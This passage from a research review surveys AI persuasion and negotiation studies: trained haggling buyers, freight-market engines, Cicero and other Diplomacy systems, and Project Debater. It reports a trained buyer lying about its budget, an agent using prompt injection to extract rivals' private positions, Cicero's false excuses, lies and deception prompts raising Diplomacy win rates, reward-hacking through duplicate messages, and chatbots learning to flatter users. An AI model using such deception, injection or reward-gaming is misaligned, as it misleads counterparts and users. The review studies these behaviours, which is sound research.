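Training the small model to persuade nearly doubled its effect, but an 8-billion-parameter model without that training still had a larger one. The choice of listener model mattered far more than training, since even the untrained small model shifted Mistral 7B by 1.34 points, over six times as much as it shifted Llama. The study's 45 human participants only judged whether the listener's changes of position were reasonable, and nobody tried to persuade them.

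Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, had more success with a 4-billion-parameter model. Their simulated listeners had hidden reasons for resisting, such as a dislike of being pressured, which the persuader had to work out. A final yes or no gives little indication of which reply made the difference, so the researchers also measured progress during the conversation. After each turn, they asked a temporary copy of the listener three yes-or-no questions, including whether it felt more open to the proposal. For each question, they subtracted the probability of "no" from that of "yes", then averaged the results. The reward for the turn was half the change in this average, so a rise from −0.2 to 0.4 gave a reward of 0.3.

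The trained model got full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of five general-purpose models. Training it with rewards only for the outcome and the overall quality of the conversation produced full agreement in 35.8%. Giving too much weight to the turn-by-turn reward produced 30.0%, because the persuader made listeners more receptive without getting them to commit.

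Part of this advantage may come from learning how the simulation works. The listeners followed written rules, such as checking whether the persuader had made a concrete request and becoming permanently resistant to any strategy repeated more than twice without progress. The trained model had 1,800 practice scenarios to learn what worked, while the general-purpose models had none. It also did well against listeners based on models it had not trained with, getting full agreement from 75% of those based on GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether its skill would transfer to people.

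## Who gets the better price, negotiation algorithms or language models?

In the few direct comparisons, specialist systems mostly got better prices than general-purpose language models. A mid-sized language model trained on price also beat much larger models without that training. But almost all of this bargaining was between programs, and none of the studies tested the newest models.

Price is a much more convenient training signal than opinion because the result of a sale is known as soon as the two sides agree.

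### Bargaining with private limits

Suppose a buyer will pay at most $50 for a lamp, the seller will accept no less than $30, and neither knows the other's limit. An offer of $31 might get the buyer a bargain or drive the seller away, while an offer of $49 will almost certainly get the lamp, but at only $1 below the buyer's limit. A negotiator's record therefore depends on both its prices and how often it reaches a deal.

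Programs that handle this trade-off are much older than chatbots. Since 2010, researchers have entered them in the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which de Avila-Armenta and colleagues call the closest thing the field has to a shared benchmark. The programs exchange offers rather than sentences, and each scores them using a private formula. For example, a laptop buyer might give price a weight of 0.7 and delivery time 0.3. An offer that scores 0.5 on price and 1.0 on delivery is then worth 0.65.

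Winning ANAC does not require a sophisticated strategy. Dave de Jonge showed that MiCRO, a strategy that neither learns nor models its opponent, outperformed the strongest entrants from four editions of the competition by exploiting regularities in the standard test problems. ANAC's negotiations are also mostly between two parties, so they don't show what happens when several sellers compete for the same customer.

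### The freight tournament

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested this in a simulated freight market, where shippers needed carriers with trucks to move their goods. Every shipper bargained with every carrier at once, and each side had up to six turns. A matching procedure then paired each shipper with at most one carrier, with shippers preferring the lowest price they had agreed and carriers the highest. A carrier could therefore agree on a price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

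Nine negotiation engines took part on both sides of the market:

- Two followed hand-written rules about when to concede and by how much.
- One made random guesses about the other side's limit and tested seven possible offers against them.
- Two were optimisers, which searched for the offer with the highest expected value.
- Two had learned to imitate the offers of the more advanced optimiser.
- Two had learned by reinforcement learning.

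The optimisers' calculation is, in words:

expected value = chance of acceptance × value if accepted + chance of refusal × value of continuing

Values run from 0 for the worst acceptable deal to 1 for the target. Suppose continuing to bargain is worth 0.4. An ambitious offer worth 0.8 with a 30% chance of acceptance has an expected value of 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.52. A modest offer worth 0.6 with an 80% chance has an expected value of 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56, so the optimiser makes the modest offer.

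Nine engines played each side. As carriers, both optimisers, one imitator and one of the reinforcement learners tied for the lead, with average margins of $80 to $99 per negotiation, while both rule-based engines lost money. The engines' results were much closer together as shippers, and the simpler rule-based engine came second.

The researchers then put nine open language models, one at a time, into a smaller market. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families and had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each competed with three engines on its own side of the market: the simpler rule-based engine, the more advanced optimiser and the better imitator. All four bargained with the same four engines on the other side. The test therefore compares how well they did against the same opponents, not how they would do if they negotiated with each other.

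Compared with the optimiser and the imitator, the language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. Their record against the rule-based engine was less one-sided, with ten losses, four wins and four unclear results. Two of those wins came from models that seldom completed a deal. A negotiator without a deal scores zero, which was enough to beat an engine that lost $61 on average. The table shows the three engines and some of the models:

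| Negotiator | Average margin as carrier | Average profit as shipper |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | $69 | $1,118 |
| Optimiser | $64 | $1,149 |
| Rule-based engine | −$61 | $1,163 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $25 | $1,264 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −$21 | $909 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −$113 | $549 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | $0 | $4 |

Llama 3.3 70B made the highest average profit of any shipper, but its lead over the engines was not statistically significant. Each model played only 40 rounds in each role, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

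Some of the failures had little to do with bargaining. DeepSeek-R1 70B completed a deal in only 2.5% of rounds. It took about 92 seconds per reply, over the 90-second limit, on the researchers' computer, which had too little graphics memory for a model of that size. A smaller DeepSeek model once forfeited a negotiation because it tried three times to accept an offer while also naming a price, which the required format did not allow. Even without DeepSeek-R1 70B, the language models would have lost at least 28 of 32 comparisons with the two strong engines, so slow replies can't explain the overall result.

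The choice of models is a bigger limitation. None of the nine was a frontier model, all date from early 2025 or before, and each had a single, untuned prompt. They could not argue for their offers, so they could not use their skill with language. The prices were synthetic, and all four authors work for Freight Technologies, which develops negotiation software for this market. The tournament is good evidence that a small specialist program can bargain better than older open models when only numbers matter, but weak evidence about current commercial models.

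A general-purpose model might also do better by writing a negotiation program than by choosing each offer itself. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite a study of games by Lehrach and colleagues, in which a language model wrote an explicit model of each game and a search program used it to choose moves. In most of the games, this combination beat language models that chose their moves directly.

### How a specialist failed when the market changed

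One of the reinforcement learners was among the best carriers in the balanced market and the best of all when carriers were scarce. It did much worse when shippers were scarce:

| Market | Carriers | Shippers | Share of negotiations in which it won a job | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers scarce | 7 | 9 | 84% | $142 |
| Balanced | 9 | 9 | 62% | $90 |
| Shippers scarce | 9 | 7 | 16% | $41 |

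The cause was probably how the engine was trained. It practised with one shipper at a time, and its reward depended only on whether they agreed and at what price. It never lost a job to a cheaper carrier during training, so it didn't learn that this could happen. When there were fewer shippers, they could take a cheaper offer from another carrier.

The margins fit this explanation. The engine earned about $146 per job won in the balanced market and $255 when shippers were scarce (average margin divided by the share of jobs won). It got high prices from the few customers it won, but it asked too much to win most jobs. It couldn't correct this because the researchers had frozen all the engines before the tournament. The engine that estimated the other side's limit also didn't account for rival carriers, and its match rate fell from 69% to 23%.

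The other reinforcement learner had trained against rivals, and it won a job at least 91% of the time in every market. But its margins as a carrier were only $29 to $36, and as a shipper it earned less than all eight rivals in two of the three markets. In one round that the researchers traced, it opened at about 94% of the most it could pay, and the other side accepted immediately.

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues blame an input meant to represent how well this engine's other negotiations were going. The input had the same neutral value throughout training, so the engine never learned to bargain harder when it had good alternatives. This explanation is plausible, but they have not yet retrained the engine to check it. The reward may also have made the engine cautious, because the engine lost points whenever a rival took the job.

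After the researchers removed two of the nine shippers, a carrier that had been among the best rarely found work, so a test in a single market could have been badly misleading. They did not test the language models under the same changes, so we don't know whether a general-purpose model would have lowered its price in response to the extra competition.

### Training a language model to haggle

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned a general-purpose model into a specialist buyer. They trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on 802 Amazon products and tested it on 128 others. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer wrote private reasoning, a message to the seller and a formal offer. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and the software prevented it from selling below cost.

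When the two sides reached a deal, the buyer's reward was:

reward = (buyer's budget − price) ÷ |buyer's budget − seller's cost|

The reward is the buyer's share of the surplus. With a budget of $50, a seller's cost of $30 and a price of $36, it is (50 − 36) ÷ (50 − 30) = 0.7. The training software needed the seller's cost to calculate the reward, but the buyer never saw that cost.

The buyer earned 0 for ending without a deal and −1 for offering more than its budget or breaking the required format. If the seller's cost was higher than the budget, any deal would have put the buyer over budget, so the buyer did best to walk away.

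At each training step, the buyer negotiated eight times for each of 64 products. The method then compared the eight attempts for each product and made the choices in the better ones more likely. For example, if seven attempts earned 0.2 and one earned 0.6, the average would be 0.25, and training would push the model towards the choices it made in the attempt that earned 0.6. Sixty steps amount to about 31,000 negotiations, none of which involved a person.

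Liu and colleagues describe four phases:

1. In the first 12 steps, the buyer learned to make low opening offers. Before training, it had opened close to its budget.
2. From step 12 to step 20, its offers were so low that many sellers refused to deal. Conversations grew longer, and the share that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point.
3. From step 20 to step 30, it raised its opening offers slightly and reached more deals.
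4. From step 30 to step 60, it lowered its opening offers again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

The reward stopped rising during the deadlock because fewer deals offset the better prices. For example, a buyer that captures 80% of the surplus in half of its negotiations has an average reward of 0.4, the same as one that captures half of the surplus in 80% of them.

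In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a cologne listed at $70. The untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered its full $56, for a reward of 0. The trained model offered $10, then $25, then $30, and told the seller "I can go no higher." This was false, since it had another $26 to spend. The seller, whose cost was $23.24, accepted $30, which gave the buyer a reward of 0.79. The model was trained only on price, and nothing in the reward discouraged lying.

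Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. The evidence is weak because they did not test the trained buyer without its messages. Low offers and repeated refusals might account for most of the improvement.

The table shows average rewards and deal rates on the test products, first with the kind of seller the buyer had trained against and then with GPT-5.4 as the seller:

| Buyer | Reward, Qwen3 seller | Deals, Qwen3 seller | Reward, GPT-5.4 seller | Deals, GPT-5.4 seller |
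|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 30B | 0.77 | 92% | 0.41 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 0.18 | 91% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion parameters | 0.34 | 91% | 0.11 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, 671 billion parameters | 0.32 | 92% | 0.12 | 93% |
| Untrained Qwen3 30B | 0.01 | 73% | −0.27 | 61% |

With the Qwen3 seller, the large general-purpose models closed about as many deals as the trained buyer but paid more. That comparison favours the trained buyer, which had trained against this seller thousands of times. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell by almost half, but so did the other buyers' rewards, and it kept its lead. It therefore seems to have learned something that also works against sellers it didn't train with.

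The figures for the GPT-5.4 seller are inconsistent. The trained buyer's average reward and its average surplus share in completed deals are both given as 0.41, which can't both be right if a quarter of its negotiations ended without a deal and earned nothing. If 0.41 is the share in completed deals, the average reward would be about 0.31. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer would be about 0.17, so the trained buyer would still be well ahead.

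The trained buyer also did best when the researchers told the seller to beg, insult or stonewall. With a begging seller, it earned 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. With a seller that refused almost everything, it earned 0.12, while GPT-5.4 earned nothing.

This improvement is far larger than any from persuasion training in the *Levers* experiments with real people. The reward was exact, the model could practise as often as the researchers liked, and it was very bad at haggling before training. A better prompt might have produced part of the gain. All the buyers had instructions to get the lowest possible price, but none had specific advice such as "open at a fifth of your budget", which may be much of what the training taught.

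### Language models and calculated strategies

Another way to judge a negotiator is to compare it with a strategy worked out from the rules of the game. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, using a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour and has private values for most colours. If one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90, moving the chip to the second player creates $0.70 for them to share.

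The researchers compared 216 people, two language models and a purpose-built Bayesian agent. The agent is a program that starts with a range of possible values for the other players' chips and rules some out after each response. If a player refuses to give five red chips for five green ones, which are worth $0.50 each to everyone, the agent rules out values below $0.50 for that player's red chips. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

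Each kind of player traded only with its own kind. The table shows how much of the maximum possible gain each kind of group achieved:

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |

The Bayesian agents' lead over GPT-4o was significant with three or four colours, but not with two. These are group totals, so they do not show which would have done better in a game that included both.

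When other players accepted GPT-4o's proposals in the three-colour game, it gave away about 1.8 chips for each one it received and gained an average of $0.44. People traded at close to one for one and gained $1.21, while the Bayesian agents gained $3.17. Judging by these trades, GPT-4o would probably have given a lot away to a Bayesian agent.

However, the Bayesian agents assume that their partners will accept any profitable trade. The other Bayesian agents did, but people may turn down a profitable trade because it seems unfair. Qian and colleagues see no reason to think the agents' behaviour would work in real negotiations, especially where the two sides have to deal with each other again.

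GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are both from 2024. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models, including newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 9,840 negotiations between language models. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. Liang and Xu compared the results with a calculated benchmark called a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, in which each side updates its beliefs from the other's offers and neither could gain by changing its strategy given its beliefs. The models did not negotiate against an opponent that played this equilibrium, so the study shows only how close they came to it.

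The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the maximum joint profit. The three most capable models averaged 98.9%. But the models took about three rounds on average, instead of the 1.25 that the theory predicts. In this game, each extra round multiplies both sides' profits by a fixed factor, so a deal in the third round keeps 81% of its value if the factor is 0.9 and only 16% if it is 0.4. After this adjustment, the models achieved 66% of the maximum, compared with 96% for the equilibrium. A round between two language models takes seconds, though, so a real company would lose much less from the delay.

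More capable models also made fewer serious mistakes. The weakest model from each company agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the mid-range models and 0% for the most capable.

Capability predicted less well who got the larger share. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to other companies' models. Liang and Xu contrast this with Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded employees' real possessions and the more capable agents got better prices. Liang and Xu found the same pattern between two OpenAI models, but not across companies.

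### How far can prompting alone go?

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of prompts, a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiation agents in February 2025. The agents then took part in 180,098 negotiations, which included the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. All the agents used the same language model, so differences between them came from their prompts. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the study's publication in *PNAS* in June 2026.

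Agents prompted to be warm, meaning friendly and understanding, did better overall because they reached more deals rather than got better terms. In the rental and job negotiations, they earned fewer points than colder agents when a deal was reached. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they made but ended more negotiations without one. For example, a warm agent that gains $40 in 80% of its negotiations would average $32, while a dominant agent that gains $50 in 60% would average $30.

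These are correlations, because the researchers did not assign warmth at random. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it needs a deal.

An earlier version of the paper, based on about 120,000 negotiations, describes two especially successful prompts. One told the agent to work through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining, and keep this plan secret. That agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. The other agent claimed the most value of all. It used prompt injection, slipping commands into its messages that made other agents reveal their private positions. Those agents rated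 it among the worst 4% to deal with. Prompt injection works only if the opponent follows instructions in the text it reads, so it would not work on a bidding engine that reads only numbers.

Other prompt changes have had mixed results. Qian and colleagues asked their models to draft three trades and choose the best, which hardly helped. Liang and Xu found that the patience levels stated in the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in profit shares that their design could explain. Preventing the models from sending messages also changed the results, for example raising the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3% when GPT-5-mini bargained with itself.

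A company that uses a general-purpose negotiator can therefore change its results considerably without training. But the MIT competition compared prompts only with one another, and its percentile rankings do not show how much money separated a good prompt from an average one. Researchers could test whether prompting can replace training by running the winning prompts on a current model against the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained.

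### Bargaining with people

People complicate these results because they care about more than money. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had participants divide 100 points with either another person or a GPT-based agent. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the first could refuse that and make a final offer. Each refusal reduced the first player's payoff to 60% of its previous value and the second player's to 40%.

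If both players cared only about points, we could work out the result backwards:

1. In the last stage, the first player could keep almost everything. After two delays, 100 points would be worth 36.
2. In the middle stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60 points, which are worth 36 to the first player after one delay. The remaining 40 would be worth 16 to the second player.
3. The first player should therefore open by offering 16 points and keeping 84, and the second player should accept.

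In earlier experiments with this kind of game, people did not behave this way, and often refused offers they considered unfair. A specialist that used the calculated strategy could therefore do badly against people, even though its reasoning is correct.

Fu and colleagues found that people offered more to other people than to the AI agent, but were about as willing to accept an unfair offer from the AI as from a person. When the AI's earnings might go to another participant, people became more willing to accept its unfair offers, and the two sides agreed sooner. Commercial negotiation software always bargains on someone's behalf, so a company might get better terms just by reminding people that its software represents a person.

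Language models have sometimes got better prices when bargaining with people. Fu and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people playing retailers bargained with language models playing suppliers. Most results resembled those of negotiations between people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only formal offers, the models got higher wholesale prices.

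In an older line of research, automated negotiators bargain with people, often by chat or over several issues at once. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested their recent specialist systems only against software. The trained buyer's approach might not work on human sellers. The sellers it faced had instructions to reach a deal within six rounds, whereas a shopkeeper offered $10 for a $70 cologne can wait for the next customer.

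## What did systems built for Diplomacy and debate show?

Cicero, the system Meta built for the board game Diplomacy, beat most of its human opponents, mainly by choosing better moves. People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people to change their plans. General-purpose models can now play full games of Diplomacy without special training, though researchers have mostly tested them against other models. Project Debater, which IBM built for formal debates, lost its best-known match to a human champion.

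Diplomacy is set in Europe just before the First World War. Seven players each control a power, such as France or Turkey, and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who holds 18 wins. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then submit their orders at the same time. Players can use their units to support each other's attacks, so it is hard to advance without allies. But promises are not binding, and players learn whether an ally has kept its word only when the orders are revealed.

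### How Cicero worked

A program can become unbeatable at a two-player game such as chess by playing against itself. This doesn't work in Diplomacy, according to Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. An earlier program that learned this way was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did badly with several human players, because it had not learned how people expect an ally to behave. Cicero therefore also learned from 125,261 games that people had played online, about 40,000 of which included messages. During a game, it worked as follows:

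1. A model trained on human games read the board and the conversations, and estimated what each player was likely to do.
2. A planner adjusted these estimates, on the assumption that players prefer moves that benefit them but rarely stray far from what people normally do.
3. The planner chose Cicero's own move. For each conversation, it also picked the move by the other player that would help Cicero most, among those the player might plausibly make. Bakhtin and colleagues call this pair of moves an intent.
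4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote several messages to fit the intent. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with a neighbour's help, for instance, the message might ask for that support.
5. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or would give useful information to an opponent.

Cicero repeated the planning whenever it sent or received a message, and played its latest plan at the end of the turn. The adjustment in step 2 is roughly:

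predicted chance of a move ∝ chance that people would make it × e^(value of the move ÷ λ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger λ keeps the prediction closer to human habits. Suppose people in Italy's position keep a certain promise 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and that keeping it is worth 0.3 to Italy and attacking 0.5. The planner predicts a 23% chance of an attack if λ is 1, and 65% if λ is 0.1. Cicero had no lie detector during play, but this calculation raised its predicted chance of betrayal when the other player had more to gain from it.

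The planner also improved the messages. Experts judged 93% of the full model's messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a version that was given neither the board nor the intent. They rated 37% of the full model's messages as particularly high quality, compared with 21% for the other version.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Its opponents did not know they were playing with an AI system, and only one mentioned a suspicion afterwards.

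Bakhtin and colleagues designed Cicero to be largely honest, but it could still mislead people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the system. When Cicero planned something that an ally would dislike, every honest message would have harmed its position, so its message filters rejected them all and Cicero went silent. On the next turn, it would often apologise for not seeing the ally's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it had picked up this excuse from human players, who often use it after a silence. Allies often accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, unless Cicero used it on them repeatedly.

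### Did Cicero win by talking?

A player's score reflects both moves and messages, so Cicero's wins can't show how persuasive it was. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* separated the two by recording players' plans before anyone sent a message. People entered their intended moves, and the researchers took Cicero's from its planner. A second program translated the messages into moves so that the researchers could compare what a player had planned, what someone else suggested, and what the player finally did.

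An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the player made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. For example, if Germany plans to move a fleet to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and Germany goes to Sweden, then England has persuaded Germany, whoever wins the game. Agreeing to a move and then not making it counted as breaking a commitment.

The researchers ran 24 games, with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. People and Cicero tried to persuade equally often, in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded more often:

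| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if everyone had played equally well. For each of the seven powers, Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people playing the same power.

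Distrust may explain part of Cicero's poor record at persuasion. Unlike the players in the 2022 league, these participants knew they would face an AI system, and by the end of a game they could usually identify it. They suspected lies in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of messages from other people. But people seem to have broken their commitments to each other about twice as often as Cicero broke its commitments to people, although the program that detected broken commitments was right only about half the time. Cicero's messages might have worked better if everyone had believed they came from a human.

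The measure also cannot show why a player changed plans. Germany might have moved to Sweden because of something Russia did or said. But this problem affects suggestions from both people and Cicero, so it does not obviously explain the gap.

The researchers also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. In some games the three sent their normal messages, in others only messages about moves, and in others random messages from old games. The most useful kind gained them 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more centres.

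Together, these results are good evidence that Cicero won mainly through strategy. Its messages may still have helped against people, who might have turned on a player that never replied. A more direct test would be to silence Cicero in some of its games with people and compare the results.

### Playing without words

In one version of Diplomacy, players cannot talk, but they can still influence each other. Zijlstra describes playing Austria in a game against Diplodocus, another Meta system, which played Italy. Diplodocus moved into Austrian territory early, which players usually see as an act of war. It then repeatedly ordered its units to support Zijlstra's, which served no tactical purpose and looked like an offer of friendship. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. This is one player's reading of one game,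 but it suggests that a specialist system can gain someone's trust without using language.

The clearest case of a trained language model matching Cicero also comes from the version of Diplomacy without talk. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a general-purpose model to choose orders for one unit at a time, which makes the problem much smaller. With three units and ten options each, the model makes three choices from ten options instead of one choice from 1,000 combinations.

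In games among five systems, with Cicero's planning search switched off, DipLLM won 22.3% of the time and Cicero won 20.5%. When DipLLM played against six copies of Cicero with the search switched on, it won more than one game in seven, the rate expected if the two systems were equally skilled. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero.

Training raised DipLLM's win rate against six copies of DipNet, an older specialist, from 6.7% to 25.2%. General-purpose models that relied on prompting alone did so badly that Xu and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. DipLLM's training also depended on specialist systems, since DipNet played the training games and a search method closely related to Cicero's planner estimated how good each move was. DipLLM's success shows that a general-purpose model can learn strategy efficiently from specialists, but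 it provides no evidence about persuasion.

### Unmodified models in full games

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets any language model play the full game, including the private talks. It describes the board in words, lists the legal moves, and gives the models several rounds of messages before they submit orders. In the main test, each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The score was:

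score = last year survived + supply centres + years left if the model won

If we count years from 1900, a model that survives to the final year, 1925, with 12 centres scores 25 + 12 = 37. One that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

Larger models generally scored higher, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The scores had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings of general chatbot quality from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The ratings therefore account for about 42% of the variation in Diplomacy scores, and skills they miss could explain much of the rest. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, a mistake that a purpose-built system would rarely make.

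These results probably understate what the models could do, because Duffy and colleagues deliberately used simple prompts. When they told Devstral-Small to attack more and stop wasting turns on defence, it won nine games out of ten as France, up from three.

Talking did not always help the stronger player. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by 3.1 points without talk but by only 0.65 points with it, a gap that could easily be chance. The other players stayed on unusually good terms with o3 even as its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that this made o3 less likely to take its allies' territory. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) also report that interacting with many players can make a strong planning model's reasoning less coherent, but they tested even older models.

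In another experiment, a model playing Turkey had one round of talks to win over six players who all considered it an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. In the experiments on political opinions, by contrast, facts and evidence were usually the most persuasive. But every listener in the Diplomacy experiment was a copy of the same small model, Mistral-Small, so the result may not apply to other models, let alone people.

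### Do models negotiate like people?

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared what models and people write. They used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from human games, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and offering reassurance. Players who used any of these tactics more often tended to gain more supply centres that year, but the strongest correlation, for discussing specific moves, was only 0.24. The tactics may also be partly a result of success, because a player who is doing well has more to offer and more reason to negotiate.

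Three small open models then each wrote a reply at 1,000 points taken from human games. All three used a different mix of tactics from the human players, particularly in how they shared personal thoughts and offered reassurance. The model that differed most had been trained mainly to reason about mathematics and code. Fine-tuning on messages from successful players made all three more human-like, but only slightly for the model that was already closest.

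Li and colleagues did not test whether the more human-like models won more games. Cicero's record is a reason to doubt that they would, since Cicero beat people despite being worse than them at persuasion.

### Training a general-purpose model on games with talk

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a large general-purpose model, Qwen3-235B, on full games of Diplomacy. Most of its reward came from gaining supply centres, but it also earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during negotiations. The project cost about $30,000.

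One training run improved the model's play and another stalled, apparently because the model never properly learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. In the successful run, the model increasingly sent duplicate messages, which earned the small reward without adding any new information. It also began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. Its language became more imperial as training went on, with royal titles and references to Napoleon.

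Some of what the trained model learned may have been useful. Yan and colleagues described ten of its habits, such as building coalitions and trading favours, in a prompt for a model without this training. That model's average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report that the difference is statistically significant, but their test result fits 20 games with each prompt rather than the ten games they describe. With ten games, the significance would be borderline.

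### Have general-purpose models faced people?

None of these experiments had a general-purpose model play a full game of Diplomacy, with talking allowed, against Cicero or people. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest equivalent in *Cooperate to Compete*, using a simpler four-player game based on Risk, with private negotiations and secret goals. They wanted talking to matter more than it does in Diplomacy, and it did. When they stopped a model from negotiating, its chance of winning fell from 22.2% to 12.3%.

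Forty students and staff from the researchers' university played 82 games, each against three models, and won 41.5% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% when it played other models from the same starting positions, while a mixture of six models averaged 22.0%. The best general-purpose model therefore did about as well as these volunteers, who were not expert players. But the human and Gemini results come from separate sets of games, so they don't show who would win if people played only against Gemini.

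People drove harder bargains than the models did. They promised to send troops to another player in about one in 16 deals, whereas Gemini did so in about half. Telling the models to negotiate more aggressively raised their win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. Some of the models' weakness in such games may therefore come from their training to be helpful, which a short prompt can partly override.

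### Project Debater

IBM's Project Debater also combined purpose-built components. According to its developers' 2021 paper in *Nature*, one searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence about the topic. Another stored general arguments that fit many debates, such as the argument that banning a product can create a black market. A third checked the opponent's speech for predicted points and prepared rebuttals to them, and a fourth arranged the material into a speech.

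In February 2019, Project Debater argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. Support for subsidies fell from 79% of the audience to 62%, and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, so Natarajan won. However, 58% of the audience said Project Debater had taught them more, compared with 20% for Natarajan, so being more informative was not enough to win. One debate is weak evidence, though, and Project Debater had few people left to convert because 79% already agreed with it.

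The 2021 paper also compared opening speeches on 78 topics. Raters scored Project Debater's speeches above those of other automated systems, including versions of GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task. The specialist's lead over GPT-2 is weak evidence about how it would compare with today's models. GPT-4 has since done at least as well as people in short written debates with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and the 2026 models out-persuaded champion debaters in text conversations. Those tests measured the opinion of the person the model was talking to, whereas Project Debater had to speak aloud and win over an audience that was also listening to its opponent.

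## What happens when a chatbot is trained on approval, engagement or sales?

Meta and IBM built Cicero and Project Debater to win. A general-purpose assistant can acquire a similar objective later if its developer trains it on users' reactions or earns money from what they buy. Chatbots trained on users' reactions can learn to flatter and mislead people, although the most detailed demonstrations used simulated users. Chatbots may not need special training to sell things. In an experiment with real people, chatbots instructed to promote certain books got nearly three times as many people to choose one of those books as a search page did.

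### How reactions become rewards

Companies usually pay people to rate a chatbot's answers during training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers might prefer ordinary users' reactions because they are free, they show what each person likes, and a chatbot that pleases people gets more use. A thumbs-up can count as a reward of 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. A developer could also reward each extra minute of conversation or each purchase.

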